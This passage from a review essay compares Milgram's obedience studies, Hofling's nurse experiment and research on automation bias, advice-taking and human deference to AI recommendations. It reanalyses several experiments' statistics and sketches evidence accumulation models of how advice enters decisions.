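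Position also mattered when two experimenters of equal apparent standing tossed a coin and the loser became the learner. At 150 volts he demanded to be let out, but his colleague ordered the teacher to continue, and 13 of 20 teachers did. The experimenter acting as learner had no more influence than an ordinary learner, although he appeared to have the same expertise as his colleague.

When both experimenters sat at the control desk and disagreed at 150 volts, 18 teachers stopped at once, one had already stopped and one gave one more shock. Milgram took this as evidence that authority needs a clear hierarchy, and some teachers tried to find out which man was in charge. But teachers also have less reason to believe the shocks are safe when two experts contradict each other. *Meta-Milgram* counts 4 obedient teachers in this condition instead of none, because it uses a second part of the procedure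 that went beyond 150 volts.

### Why people obeyed the experimenter

Milgram's own explanation was the "agentic state", in which people see themselves as instruments for carrying out someone else's wishes. They feel responsible to the authority for doing the job well, but not for what the job does to others. When asked afterwards why they had continued, participants often said they were only doing what they had been told.

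Critics thought many of Milgram's participants had simply trusted an expert. *The Milgram Paradigm After 35 Years* (Blass, 1999) describes how Milgram's position changed. In an interview published in 1976, he said he had studied people with a perceived right to control others, not people with expertise. By 1983 he accepted that participants saw the experimenter as both the person in charge and an expert, and he welcomed experiments that might separate the two.

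Blass showed students a film of an obedient participant and asked them to rank six explanations for his behaviour. The experimenter's expertise and his right to give orders received similar average ranks, 2.31 and 2.40. This is evidence about how observers explain obedience, which may differ from what causes it.

Individual participants could feel both influences. Mr Gino, as Milgram calls him, took his orders by telephone and obeyed to the end. He said that Yale knew more than he did, and that he would have been less nervous with the experimenter in the room, because on his own he would have felt responsible if the learner had passed out. An electrical engineer who stopped at 255 volts drew on his own expertise to reject the experimenter's reassurance, saying that he knew what shocks did to people.

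A third explanation is that people continued because they believed in the research. Haslam, Reicher and Millard (2015) call this "engaged followership" in *Shock Treatment*. On this account, people obey if they identify with science and the experimenter, and refuse if they identify more with the learner.

Their most striking evidence concerns the experimenter's four standard prompts. The experimenter first said "please continue", then that the experiment required it, and then that it was essential. Only the fourth prompt, that teachers had no other choice, was a clear order, and teachers nearly always refused after hearing it. They had already resisted three prompts by then, which might explain the refusals. But when researchers gave different prompts to different people in a later study, the fourth was still the least effective.

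This result is evidence against the idea that people blindly carry out orders, but it doesn't show that rank is irrelevant. A polite request from a person in charge can be as influential as an order. The statement "you have no other choice" was also plainly false, which encouraged people to contradict it.

Haslam and colleagues also restaged five of Milgram's variations with 14 professional actors, who stayed in character as volunteers but did not know what the experiment would involve. Actors who identified more with the experimenter than with the learner gave stronger shocks. However, the researchers measured identification in interviews afterwards, when the actors may have been making sense of what they had just done, and the sample was too small to settle the question.

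Matthew Hollander and Jason Turowetz examined Milgram's recorded interviews and found that participants often said they had trusted the experimenter not to let them do serious harm. Few mentioned a commitment to science. In *A truth that does not always speak its name*, Haslam and Reicher reply that these answers are compatible with engaged followership. This is possible, since people tend to trust those whose aims they share. But trust in the experimenter's knowledge would produce the same answers without any shared aim, and that explanation is closer to what participants said.

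Responsibility still seems to matter, even if the agentic state describes it wrongly. FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, a teaching resource, summarises work by Burger, Girgis and Manning (2011) in which feeling personally responsible was important in people's decisions to resist. Concern for the learner made people reluctant but didn't necessarily make them stop.

The three explanations apply differently to machines. A machine can easily seem more expert than its user, but its orders probably carry authority only if someone with rank backs it, as the absent experimenter backed the man he put in charge. Engaged followership would depend on whether users share the purpose the machine serves, such as safer prescribing.

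### The nurses and the telephoned overdose

In a field experiment that Charles Hofling and colleagues published in 1966, an unknown "doctor" telephoned nurses on hospital wards and asked them to give a patient 20 milligrams of an unfamiliar drug. The label listed a maximum daily dose of 10 milligrams, and hospital rules barred doctors from prescribing by telephone. Twenty-one of the 22 nurses set out to give the capsules, which were harmless, before an observer stopped them.

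Social psychologists teach this as a case of obedience, because doctors had a recognised right to instruct nurses. It also has every element of a commission error except the machine, since the nurses received a wrong recommendation and could read the label that contradicted it.

The Hofling experiment also shows both ways of making a commission error, as some nurses trusted the doctor's knowledge over the label and others failed to check. According to Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)*, about half of the nurses who complied had noticed the overdose and assumed that a doctor's dose must be safe, while the rest never noticed it. Nobody asked the nurses whether they felt responsible, so the experiment is not evidence for the agentic state.

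Nurses complied far less in a later experiment by Steven Rank and Cardell Jacobson (1977), who changed several conditions. The overdose ordered by telephone was of Valium, a drug the nurses knew well, and they could talk to colleagues before acting. According to *Hofling et al. (1966)*, a set of student revision cards from Get Revising, 2 of 18 nurses complied.

The caller in the later experiment used the name of a real doctor whom the nurses knew, which should have made his right to give orders more convincing. Weaker authority is therefore an unlikely reason for the drop in obedience. More likely reasons are that the nurses knew the drug and could consult someone. A nurse who knows the usual dose of Valium can tell that an order is wrong without checking the label. But the experiment changed both conditions, so their effects can't be separated, and nurses' relations with doctors may also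 have changed in the intervening decade.

### Authority and responsibility in automation research

In 1996 Mosier and Skitka proposed three causes of automation bias. People might use an aid to save mental effort, regard the computer as an authority, or feel less responsible because the computer shares the task. The last two apply ideas from social psychology to machines.

In an early test, Skitka's flight simulation, students who had flown with the monitor rated two statements about whether it had let them "off-load responsibility" for the gauges and the map. Those who agreed more strongly had followed more of its wrong recommendations (commission errors), with a correlation of 0.66. These errors also correlated at 0.59 with the belief that the monitor made them more accurate.

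Both relationships are strong for this kind of research, but they come from only 39 students. The 95 per cent intervals overlap widely (about 0.44 to 0.81 and 0.34 to 0.76), so the results don't show that responsibility mattered more than perceived accuracy. The students also answered after the flights, when someone who had hardly looked at the gauges might reasonably say that the monitor had been responsible for them.

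"Responsibility" is ambiguous here too. A student may have handed over the job of watching the gauges but still felt just as answerable for mistakes. In that case the correlation would reflect a division of labour, which is close to the effort-saving explanation. The correlation would support Milgram's idea only if students also felt that errors were the monitor's fault.

Skitka writes that students who thought the monitor most reliable made the fewest errors, but the correlations in the same report show the opposite. Students who thought it had given more wrong recommendations tended to follow fewer of them (a correlation of −0.44). Those who rated it as more reliable therefore tended to make more errors, as one would expect if trust reduces checking.

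Summaries of the evidence on belief in the computer's authority also differ in emphasis, but they are compatible. In their 2000 paper, Skitka, Mosier and Mark Burdick attributed commission errors partly to a failure to take other information into account and partly to a belief in the superior judgement of automated aids. Jovchevski and colleagues stress that the same paper found only a relatively weak relationship between that belief and commission errors. The 2000 paper therefore gives the belief a minor part in commission errors and doesn't portray automation bias as mainly submission to a superior mind.

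Jovchevski and colleagues add that in earlier work by Skitka's group, the same belief strongly predicted whether people would follow a computer against other evidence. In that work, people had all the evidence in front of them. So belief in the computer may matter most once people have seen a conflict and must decide which source to trust, while attention and effort may matter more when they have to look for the evidence.

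This also fits Skitka's written scenarios, because a belief that only some students hold can predict individual choices even when students show no preference on average.

### Making people answer for their decisions

If people follow machines because they feel less responsible, making them answer for their decisions should help. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this in the 2000 paper by telling some students they would have to justify their performance in the flight simulation. Cummings (2006), in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design*, reports that these students made fewer omission and commission errors and performed better overall.

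The effect of accountability depended on what students had to answer for. Errors fell when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Accountability seems to have worked by directing their attention to the task they expected to be questioned about. This is good evidence that people can check more when they have a reason to, but it doesn't show that the students had previously felt the monitor was to blame. The prospect of an interview could make anyone try harder, whatever had made them careless before.

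Mosier and colleagues varied whether professional pilots had to account for their performance in simulated flights and found no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whichever group they were in, were more likely to check the automation and made fewer errors. The researchers looked for this pattern only after the main test had shown no effect, and careful pilots may both check more and describe themselves as more accountable.

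The two experiments don't necessarily conflict. Students in a psychology laboratory have little to lose, so an interview may be their first reason to take the gauges seriously. Airline pilots already answer to their employers and regulators, so an experimenter's questions add little accountability.

Accountability can also encourage people to follow a machine. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers about tools that predict whether a defendant will reoffend. Many did not think the tools were especially reliable but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. A judge who releases a defendant against the tool's advice may have to explain that choice if the defendant reoffends, while a judge who followed the advice can point to the score.

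The effect therefore depends on which decisions people expect to defend. If an organisation asks for reasons only when staff overrule a system, staff have a reason to agree with it. If the organisation also asks them to explain agreement, or reviews the accuracy of their decisions, agreeing no longer protects them from scrutiny.

### Orders from robots and computers

Few experiments test whether people will take orders from a machine. In one by Derek Cormier and colleagues (2013), either a human or a small humanoid robot urged participants to keep renaming computer files, an extremely tedious task. With the human, 86 per cent continued to the end of the 80-minute session, compared with 46 per cent with the robot. The robot had considerable influence, but participants knew that researchers had put it there, so they may have been obeying the researchers.

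In another experiment, Paul Robinette and colleagues (2016) had a robot guide people to a meeting room and then filled the corridor with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot when it directed them to an exit, although it had just guided half of them badly. They could have left by the door they had come in through. In smaller follow-up tests, some people even stayed with a robot that pointed towards a dark room with no visible exit.

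A robot that points to an exit gives guidance more than orders, so following it looks like deference to expert authority. People may have assumed that an emergency robot had information they lacked. The alarm also left them little time to think. Many probably guessed that the researchers would not let them come to harm, just as Milgram's participants trusted the experimenter.

Outside the laboratory, computers often convey an institution's commands. *Computer says no* (Weggemans, 2025) describes how American airport staff enforced a government watch list that wrongly matched innocent people to terrorism suspects. They kept an airline pilot out of his own aircraft, although he was certified to carry a gun in the cockpit, and removed an 18-month-old girl from a plane. Some security staff admitted acting against their own judgement.

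People who remove a toddler from a plane as a suspected terrorist probably have little faith in the computer's accuracy. They are more likely to think they have no right to make an exception. Weggemans argues that people learn to respond to signs of authority, such as uniforms and titles, and that technology can provide similar signs. But Weggemans also asks whether people are really recognising the authority of the machine's designers. In the case of the watch list, the government's authority is enough to explain why people comply.

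### The moral buffer

Cummings argues that computer interfaces can act as a "moral buffer" between people and the harm they cause. A person who launches a missile from a screen a thousand miles away doesn't see its victims. If the software has also recommended the target, the person may feel that the software made the decision. Cummings thinks the danger is greater when people regard the interface as a legitimate authority.

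The argument combines two kinds of distance that Milgram's experiments can separate. One is distance from the victim. When the learner was in another room and could not be heard complaining, 26 of 40 teachers continued to the end. The number fell to 16 when he sat in the same room and to 12 when the teacher had to hold his hand on the shock plate. (Cummings gives the refusal rate with the learner in sight as 70 per cent, but that is the figure for holding his hand. It was 60 per cent when he was merely in the room.)

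The other is distance from the act. In another variation, participants only read out the questions while someone else pressed the switch, and 37 of 40 stayed to the end. Many people who work with AI systems are in a similar position, since they enter data or approve a list while the system or another person does the rest.

These results support the claim that remoteness makes harm easier, but they involve no computers. A letter, a telephone or a long chain of clerks could create the same distance. To show that a recommendation from software adds to the effect, researchers would have to hold the distance constant and compare people who receive the recommendation with people who don't.

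In Milgram's experiments, obedience rose when participants were farther from the victim and fell when the experimenter gave orders by telephone. An interface may distance its user from both the people affected and any commander who could insist. Which of these opposing effects is stronger probably depends on whether anyone monitors the user's choices.

The moral buffer also differs from automation bias, which involves mistakes about the facts, such as whether an aircraft is hostile. Someone behind a moral buffer may know the facts and still feel that they are not responsible for the outcome, so better gauges would not help.

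### Weighing an authority's word or letting it replace one's own reasons

Deference means letting a source's judgement replace one's own. Some philosophers argue that a sensible person should sometimes defer.

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an order from a legitimate authority replaces some of a person's other reasons for and against an action, rather than just adding to them. He called this the pre-emption thesis. In his view, an authority is normally legitimate if people would act better, by their own reasons, when they follow its orders than when they decide for themselves. For example, when two people ask an arbitrator to settle a dispute, the arbitrator's decision is already based on their arguments. If they weigh those arguments again alongside the decision, they count them twice and defeat the purpose of asking.

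Linda Zagzebski extended the thesis to belief in *Epistemic Authority* (2012). She argues that if I have good reason to think I will get nearer the truth by believing what someone else believes than by working it out myself, I should let the fact that they believe it replace my own reasons on the question.

Opponents reply that an expert's word is evidence like any other, so a person should always consider all the evidence, even if the expert's opinion usually outweighs the rest. Jennifer Lackey, for example, thinks we should treat experts as advisers whose testimony we assess. She objects that people who set aside their own reasons would have no way to notice when an authority says something outrageous.

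The scan case shows when the two views differ. Suppose again that the AI system is right 90 per cent of the time and the clinician 80 per cent, with independent errors, and that cancer and no cancer are equally likely beforehand. If the AI system indicates cancer and the clinician disagrees, the chance of cancer is 69 per cent (odds of 9 to 4).

On either view, the clinician would report probable cancer. But a clinician who lets the verdict replace their own reading will be 90 per cent confident, while one who combines the two will be 69 per cent confident. If the older scan also points against cancer, and is right 80 per cent of the time independently of the rest, it gives odds of 4 to 1 against cancer. The combined odds are then 9 to 16 for cancer, a 36 per cent chance. A clinician who weighs all the evidence would now change the report back to "harmless", while one who defers would still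 report probable cancer.

If the AI system has already analysed the older scan and used it well, its verdict includes that evidence, and a clinician who counts it again makes the mistake that Raz describes. If the system has not analysed the scan, deferring to its verdict wastes information. Supporters of total evidence can accept both points, because evidence that the system has fully used adds nothing once its verdict is known.

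The best argument for replacing one's own judgement with a source's is that people weigh evidence badly. In the datasets that Berger and colleagues combined, people who disagreed with advice would have done better by always switching to it than they did by choosing for themselves. Always following the better source can beat judging case by case, even if perfect weighing would beat both. But the rule needs limits, and someone has to know where the source is better.

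Raz allows people to reject an authority's clear mistakes, which are not necessarily large ones. If someone adds up a long list of whole numbers and gets a fraction, anyone can see the error without redoing the sum, whereas a whole-number answer that is wrong by thousands may be impossible to spot. A similar exception for AI would let a clinician reject a marking on the wrong patient's scan but not reopen every difficult diagnosis. However, many of a system's mistakes will look like difficult diagnoses, so the exception would not cover them.

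Jovchevski and colleagues describe a loan officer who thinks a small business with irregular income is probably creditworthy, but an AI system labels it high-risk. The officer knows that the system was trained on data with too few short-term freelance workers, yet follows it because it has usually been accurate. Both philosophical views count this as a mistake. The system's good record doesn't extend to such applicants, so its label shouldn't replace the officer's own reasons, and someone who weighs all the evidence should give it less weight.

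Jovchevski and colleagues accept that deferring to a machine can be rational when it reliably does much better than people at something they cannot verify. They object to deferring after seeing evidence that the machine is wrong, because they think this compromises a person's autonomy and, in high-stakes work, the duty to exercise human judgement. A defender of pre-emption could answer that a person also exercises judgement in deciding when to defer.

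Milgram's obedient participants felt that the experimenter was responsible for their actions. But a clinician who defers to a system for good reasons has decided that it is worth following on a particular kind of scan, and a patient can fairly ask the clinician to defend that decision.

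## Experiments that could tell one phenomenon from several

In all four traditions, people follow a source more when they think it is more reliable than they are. In advice-taking studies, judges give experts more weight. The students in Skitka's written scenarios mostly chose the more reliable source, and people conform to robots mainly when unsure. An electrical engineer defied Milgram's experimenter because he trusted his own knowledge of shocks. If people in all these cases were comparing the source's reliability with their own, the four names may describe one behaviour in different settings.

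*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) describes earlier research on aids that give a yes-or-no verdict, such as alarms. Operators became more willing to answer "yes" when the aid indicated "yes", but the shift was smaller than it should have been. This is very close to advice discounting, in which people give advice too little weight, although human factors researchers discovered it separately and describe it in other terms.

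### A framework built on comparison

In the most developed account of this kind, Dzindolet and colleagues match Mosier and Skitka's three causes of automation bias (effort, authority and shared responsibility) with three processes that make groups of people less productive than they could be.

The first process is cognitive. People may use an aid's answer as a shortcut when it arrives before they have decided. This can explain why people follow aids too much, but not why they ignore them.

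The second process, called social, can explain both. People compare how reliable they think the aid is with how reliable they think they are, and the result is the aid's "perceived utility". Both estimates can be wrong, since people tend to overrate themselves and to expect nearly perfect performance from machines. Suppose an aid is right 90 per cent of the time and its user 80 per cent. A user who puts their own accuracy at 92 per cent will neglect the aid, and one who puts the aid's accuracy at 99 per cent may stop questioning it. The comparison also explains why people don't always use a better aid more. Raising its reliability from 60 to 75 per cent should make no difference to someone who thinks they are right 80 per cent of the time.

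The third process is motivational. People put in less effort when it seems unnecessary, when success is unlikely to bring a reward, or when the result isn't worth the work. Tiredness, boredom and other tasks make the work harder. In a 1993 experiment by Parasuraman and others, people relied too much on an automated monitor only if they also had two other tasks to do by hand.

How people compare their own reliability with an aid's also affects this process, because those who think the aid is much better will feel that their own effort is unnecessary. One belief could therefore make a person both accept an aid's answer and stop checking it, which is the best argument for treating automation bias and advice-taking as the same thing. But the framework also includes influences that don't depend on reliability, such as a wish to feel in control and a sense of obligation to rely on oneself, so it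 doesn't show that there is only one cause.

### What the comparison leaves unexplained

People sometimes choose the source they know to be worse. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, call these choices "action errors" and distinguish them from appraisal errors, in which people misjudge which source is better. The students who staked their pay on their own answers after learning that the aid was far more accurate may have made either kind of error. A comparison of reliabilities can explain their choice only if they didn't believe the feedback.

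Reliability can also make little difference. Parasuraman's participants relied too much both on a monitor that was right 87.5 per cent of the time and on one that was right 56.25 per cent of the time. They relied on the monitor appropriately only when its reliability kept changing. Dzindolet and colleagues reply that reliability affects use only if it changes whether people think the aid is better than they are. To explain this result, participants would have to believe that even the less reliable monitor, which was barely better than chance, was better than they were.

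Who makes the final decision seems to matter as well. Chugunova and Sele (2020), in *We and It*, reviewed 118 experiments on how people deal with machines and found that people willingly use automated support, sometimes too willingly, but dislike handing over the decision itself. The machine can be equally reliable in both cases.

A comparison of reliabilities also can't easily explain why judges favoured forecasts labelled as their own, why Asch's participants made fewer errors when they wrote their answers down, or why Milgram's experimenter had less influence over the telephone.

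To be testable, the single account has to predict that a change in the situation will affect whether people follow a source only if it changes how reliable the source seems. A defender could widen the account to include comfort, effort and obligation, so that people follow a source whenever doing so seems worthwhile, but it would then fit the opposite of every result above as well as the results themselves.

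### What each account predicts

The table compares the single account with three others, in which people follow because they don't check, because disagreeing is uncomfortable, or because the source has a right to command. "Tested" means researchers have made the change in the kind of experiment the account comes from, and "untested" means none of the main experiments of that kind made it.

| Change | Comparing reliability | Failing to check | Discomfort at disagreeing | Right to command |
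|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call the source a machine, not a person | Depends on which seems more accurate. Tested: 0.12 to 0.16 more weight for algorithms | No change. Untested where people must look for the evidence | Less following. Tested: mixed results | Less, unless someone in charge backs the machine. Tested: 86% persisted for a person, 46% for a robot |
| Make contradicting evidence easy to see | No change if people know it exists. Untested | Much less following. Partly tested: 65% of wrong prompts followed in the simulator, no preference for the computer on paper | Little change. Partly tested: 37% errors with the lines in plain view | Little change. Partly tested: half of the compliant nurses had noticed the overdose |
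| State reliabilities | More following of the better source. Tested: weight of 0.48 for good advisors, 0.32 for poor ones | Less checking of better aids. Tested: no effect with the camouflaged soldiers | No change. Untested | No change. Untested |
| Let people answer in private | No change. Untested | No change. Untested | Less following. Tested: errors fell from 37% to 12.5% | Less following. Partly tested: 26 of 40 obeyed in person, 9 of 40 by telephone |
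| Make people accountable | No change. Untested | Less following. Tested: worked for students, not for pilots | Depends on the audience. Untested | Depends on whom they answer to. Untested |
| Remove the source's right to command | No change. Untested | No change. Untested | No change. Untested | Less following. Tested: 11 of 20 obeyed an appointed man, 4 of 20 an unappointed one |

Researchers have mostly varied the factors that should matter under their own theories. Social psychologists varied privacy and rank but rarely told participants how often the group or the experimenter was right. Human factors researchers varied the machine's reliability but rarely let people overrule it in private. The existing results therefore can't show whether privacy matters less with a machine than with a group, or whether Asch's participants would have conformed less if they had been told the majority's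 error rate.

Accountability is the experimental change that has transferred most successfully. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) describes its effect on automation bias as important for elected judges and other experts in the public eye. But fear of criticism can also lead judges to follow a risk score, so the effect on students may not apply to them.

### The same score from an algorithm or an expert

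If automation bias is specific to machines, people should be more likely to follow a machine than a person when other evidence contradicts the advice. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2022), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, tested this in three experiments in the Netherlands. Participants played school board members deciding which of three new teachers would lose her job. For each teacher, they saw a short written evaluation from the personnel department and a score from 1 to 10 that predicted her future performance. Half read that a machine-learning algorithm had produced the scores, and half that consultants had. Both groups read that the scores were 95 per cent accurate.

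The teacher with the lowest score never had the worst written evaluation, so participants had to choose which source to follow. The first two experiments used members of the public, who can sit on such boards. The table shows how many participants dismissed the teacher with the lowest score.

| Experiment | Participants | Algorithm | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 605 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
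| Second | 904 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
| Combined | 1,509 | 11.1% | 10.5% |

The combined result is compatible with the algorithm label lowering the figure by about two percentage points or raising it by about four, so a large preference for the machine is very unlikely under these conditions.

In the third experiment, Alon-Barkat and Busuioc surveyed 1,345 civil servants, who followed the score significantly less when it came from an algorithm than when it came from experts. The survey took place in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government had resigned over the childcare benefits scandal. Tax officials, aided by an algorithm that used nationality to flag suspicious claims, had wrongly accused thousands of families of fraud. Among the 498 respondents who had not known that public bodies used algorithms, 6.9 per cent followed the algorithm and 8.8 per cent the experts, a difference that could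 be due to chance. This fits the comparison account, since those who knew about such systems had recent reasons to think them unreliable.

These experiments count against a special deference to machines, but they don't test the form of automation bias that human factors researchers usually see, because the evidence against the score stood beside it in the same small table and nobody had to look for it. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also define automation bias as following an algorithm more than a human expert when similar evidence contradicts both, which is algorithm appreciation with contrary evidence added. If participants had followed each source 60 per cent of the time, the experiment would have shown no automation bias by this definition, even though most would have disregarded the evaluations.

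It isn't clear that following the score was a mistake, because there was no correct answer and only the score had a stated accuracy. But about 80 per cent of participants dismissed the teacher with the worst written evaluation. If they were simply comparing reliabilities, they must have thought the personnel department was right more than 95 per cent of the time, or not believed the score's stated accuracy. Perhaps they found a description of how someone teaches more persuasive than a number.

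Whether people followed the advice also depended on whom it concerned. In the second experiment, 12.3 per cent followed a low score for a teacher with a Moroccan surname, and 8.6 per cent followed the same score for a teacher with a Dutch surname. The evidence for this difference is fairly weak, and the civil servants showed the opposite pattern. Still, a teacher's surname is unrelated to the reliability of the source, and the bias did not differ significantly between algorithms and experts.

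### When the direction of the error matters

A newer experiment with the same basic design did find a difference between machine and human suggestions. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, asked 1,339 Greek teachers to mark a student's exercise. The teachers saw a list showing which of its five answers were right, along with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10. Half read that a colleague had given this mark, the other half that an algorithm had. Some teachers got an exercise that deserved an 8, which made the suggestion too harsh, and others got one that deserved a 2, which made it too lenient.

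When the suggested mark was harsh, teachers' own marks differed from the fair mark by an average of 1.39 points if the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's and 1.59 points if it was labelled as an algorithm's. The average error was therefore 14 per cent larger with the algorithm label, or 22 per cent larger in the paper's regression. When the suggestion was lenient, the label made no significant difference.

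Neither general trust in machines nor general distrust of them can explain why the label mattered in only one direction. The teachers' opinions of the source don't easily explain it either. Goulas and colleagues attribute over half of the effect to perceptions of the algorithm's ability and responsibility, but they report that teachers rated the algorithm well below the colleague in both situations. If so, teachers gave more influence to the source they thought less of, the reverse of what the comparison account predicts. The teachers gave their ratings after marking, so some may have been judging the mistake they had just seen.

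No group marked the exercise without a suggestion, so the experiment can't show how much the suggested 5 influenced teachers under either label. If it had tested only lenient errors, it would have found that the source made no difference, much as the first two Dutch experiments did.

### Human and AI aids in nine countries

Horowitz and Kahn varied the source of advice and its apparent quality in an experiment with about 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. In each of ten rounds, participants had seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft and decided whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. They then usually received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn described the source either as having "undergone extensive testing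 and training" or as still going through it, and made the recommendation right or wrong at random.

People changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice, and did so more often when the source had completed its training, whether it was human or AI. Neither kind of source was more influential in general, because people switched most often for the human analyst when the source was fully trained and for the AI when it was not.

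One of the paper's regressions appears to contradict this, because it gives the AI label an effect of 4.5 percentage points. But that regression covers 90,160 rounds, and participants received advice in only 80,158 of them. In the other 10,002 they could not switch. If the regression counts those rounds as "no switch", it compares AI advice with a mixture of human advice and no advice. Suppose people switched in 23 per cent of rounds for both sources. The rate in the mixture would be about 18.4 per cent, so the AI label would seem to have an effect of 4.6 points, almost exactly the reported figure, even though it made no difference.

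Self-confidence also mattered. As the comparison account predicts, people who got none of five practice aircraft right switched more often after advice from the AI (in over 25 per cent of rounds) than those who got all five right (18 per cent). The exception was advice from the fully trained human analyst, after which people switched about 24 per cent of the time however well they had done in practice.

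The predicted rate of switching rose from 20 per cent among people with the least background in AI to 25 per cent among those with a middling amount, then fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the middle group as most prone to automation bias. But switching includes following correct advice, so these rates show how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

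### Whether following too much and too little are opposites

If a single tendency to follow advice explains all these phenomena, people who are less easily misled by bad advice should also reject more good advice. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* treats automation bias and algorithm aversion as opposites in this way. Kahn and colleagues tested this prediction by giving the aircraft task to 236 West Point cadets in 2025 and comparing them with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier experiment.

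In the easier rounds, cadets followed wrong AI advice 3.9 per cent of the time and the public 9.0 per cent. Both groups rejected correct advice about equally often (44.4 and 45.1 per cent). Kahn and colleagues conclude that the two errors are separate, since the cadets followed wrong advice less often without rejecting correct advice more often.

The second pair of figures can't support that conclusion. The paper describes the rounds as ones in which the AI contradicted the participant's first answer, but its count of 1,592 is close to the expected number of easy rounds with any AI advice (702 people playing five rounds each, with advice in about 45 per cent of them, gives about 1,580). The count therefore seems to include rounds in which the advice agreed with the first answer. If so, people who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it would count as averse to algorithms. This must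 have happened more often to the cadets, who were much better at the task (77 per cent correct in practice, against 52 for the public), so they may really have rejected good advice less often than the public did.

The first pair of figures is more trustworthy, but its denominator is misleading because it includes rounds with correct advice. In a model restricted to wrong advice, the cadets followed the advice 8.3 per cent of the time and the public 18.2 per cent. West Point's training may explain the difference, as the researchers suggest, but the cadets also differed from the public in ability and took part three years later.

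The cadets switched nearly twice as often for fully trained sources as for the others, and almost equally often for human analysts and AI. They seem to have responded to signs of quality and ignored the human or AI label, as we would expect if people only compared reliabilities.

### A model of how advice enters a decision

All these experiments record what people decided, but response times can also show how the advice affected them. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues fitted a model to both decisions and response times in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*. Participants in this air traffic study watched two aircraft approach the same point and had eight seconds to judge whether the aircraft would pass dangerously close to each other.

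The model belongs to a family called evidence accumulation models, and it works as follows:

1. The person has two running totals, one for "conflict" and one for "no conflict". Each starts at a low, slightly random level.
2. What the person sees on the screen makes the matching total rise faster and the other rise more slowly.
3. The aid's recommendation can have the same two effects. It can speed up the total it favours (excitation) and slow down the other (inhibition).
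4. The first total to reach a threshold determines the answer, and the time it takes determines how quickly the person responds. A higher threshold makes people slower but more accurate.

Excitation and inhibition have different consequences when the aid is wrong. Suppose that each total starts at 0 and has to reach 60. The aircraft are not in conflict, and the display alone adds 20 a second to "no conflict" and 10 to "conflict". Without advice, the person correctly answers "no conflict" after three seconds. Now the aid wrongly recommends "conflict":

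| Effect of the advice | "No conflict" reaches 60 | "Conflict" reaches 60 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 3 seconds | 6 seconds | Right, after 3 seconds |
| Inhibition: takes 8 a second from "no conflict" | 5 seconds | 6 seconds | Right, after 5 seconds |
| Excitation: adds 15 a second to "conflict" | 3 seconds | 2.4 seconds | Wrong, after 2.4 seconds |

With inhibition, the person hesitates but still decides from the display, though a greater slowdown could also lead them to the wrong answer. With strong excitation, they quickly follow the aid. Excitation could produce an answer even with a blank screen, because its 15 a second would reach 60 in four seconds. Inhibition could never do this, because it only slows the other total.

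Twenty-four people each made 2,400 decisions, half with an aid that was right 90 per cent of the time. They were right 94 per cent of the time when the aid was right, compared with 89 per cent on similar pairs without it, but only 73 per cent when it was wrong. The model fitted these results best if the advice worked by inhibition. Participants had good reason to keep looking at the aircraft, because they knew they would lose much more money by accepting wrong advice than by rejecting correct advice.

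In *Automated decision aids*, Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2022) then compared an aid that was right 75 per cent of the time with one that was right 95 per cent. The better aid had more influence on choices and response times, and people trusted it more. Participants mainly used the 75 per cent aid as an advisor, but the 95 per cent aid's recommendations added directly to the total for the recommended answer, as evidence from the display did.

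This result can be used to argue for one phenomenon or for several. Reliability alone moved people from one kind of following to the other, with no change of task or source, which could suggest a single phenomenon. Someone who believes in several can reply that the two kinds of following are different processes, and that only one of them can replace the evidence on the screen. The second reading follows the model more closely, because if reliability only changed the amount of influence, a better aid would have had more of the same effect.

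The model still infers these processes from choices and response times, without a record of where people looked. A fast answer that agrees with the aid could come from someone who ignored the aircraft or from someone who glanced at them and gave the advice heavy weight. The difference in incentives could also matter as much as reliability, since the 90 per cent reliable aid worked by inhibition when errors of trust were heavily penalised.

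### Whether the same people follow everything

Another experiment could test whether the same people respond similarly to advice, automated aids and majorities. If one disposition leads people to follow all three, a person who gives advice little weight should also catch a faulty aid's mistakes and resist a wrong majority. If the causes differ, someone could discount an advisor's opinion but accept an automated alarm without checking it.

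People differ within each task. Some of Asch's participants never followed the group, while others usually did. Dzindolet and colleagues describe a simulated orange juice plant in which some people preferred manual control and others preferred automatic control. Hardly any changed their preference during a session, even after a failure. *Automated decision aids* reports that, in the air-traffic experiment with two aids, the aid's advice influenced people's decisions more directly when they trusted it more.

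But the traits associated with following advice vary between tasks. Goulas and colleagues found the most deference to the algorithm among younger, highly educated teachers who were confident with technology. In the aircraft task, the people who knew most about AI switched least. These results may be compatible, since confidence with technology differs from knowledge of AI, but they don't suggest a single type of deferential person.

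None of these experiments gave the same people an advice task, a faulty aid and a wrong majority, so they can't show whether the tendencies go together. An experiment that did would need many observations of each person. Random variation in two measures weakens the correlation between them:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

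"Reliability" here means how consistently a measure ranks people, from 0 to 1. If two tendencies have a true correlation of 0.6 and each measure has a reliability of 0.25, the observed correlation will be only 0.15, and researchers could easily conclude that the tendencies are unrelated. A single wrong diagnosis after a long series of correct ones, as in the space capsule simulation, is a realistic test of automation bias but a very poor measure of one person's tendency toward it.

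A high correlation would also be hard to interpret, because people with little confidence in themselves might follow advisors, alarms and groups for three different reasons. Researchers have to change the situation to identify causes.

### An experiment that would cross the main factors

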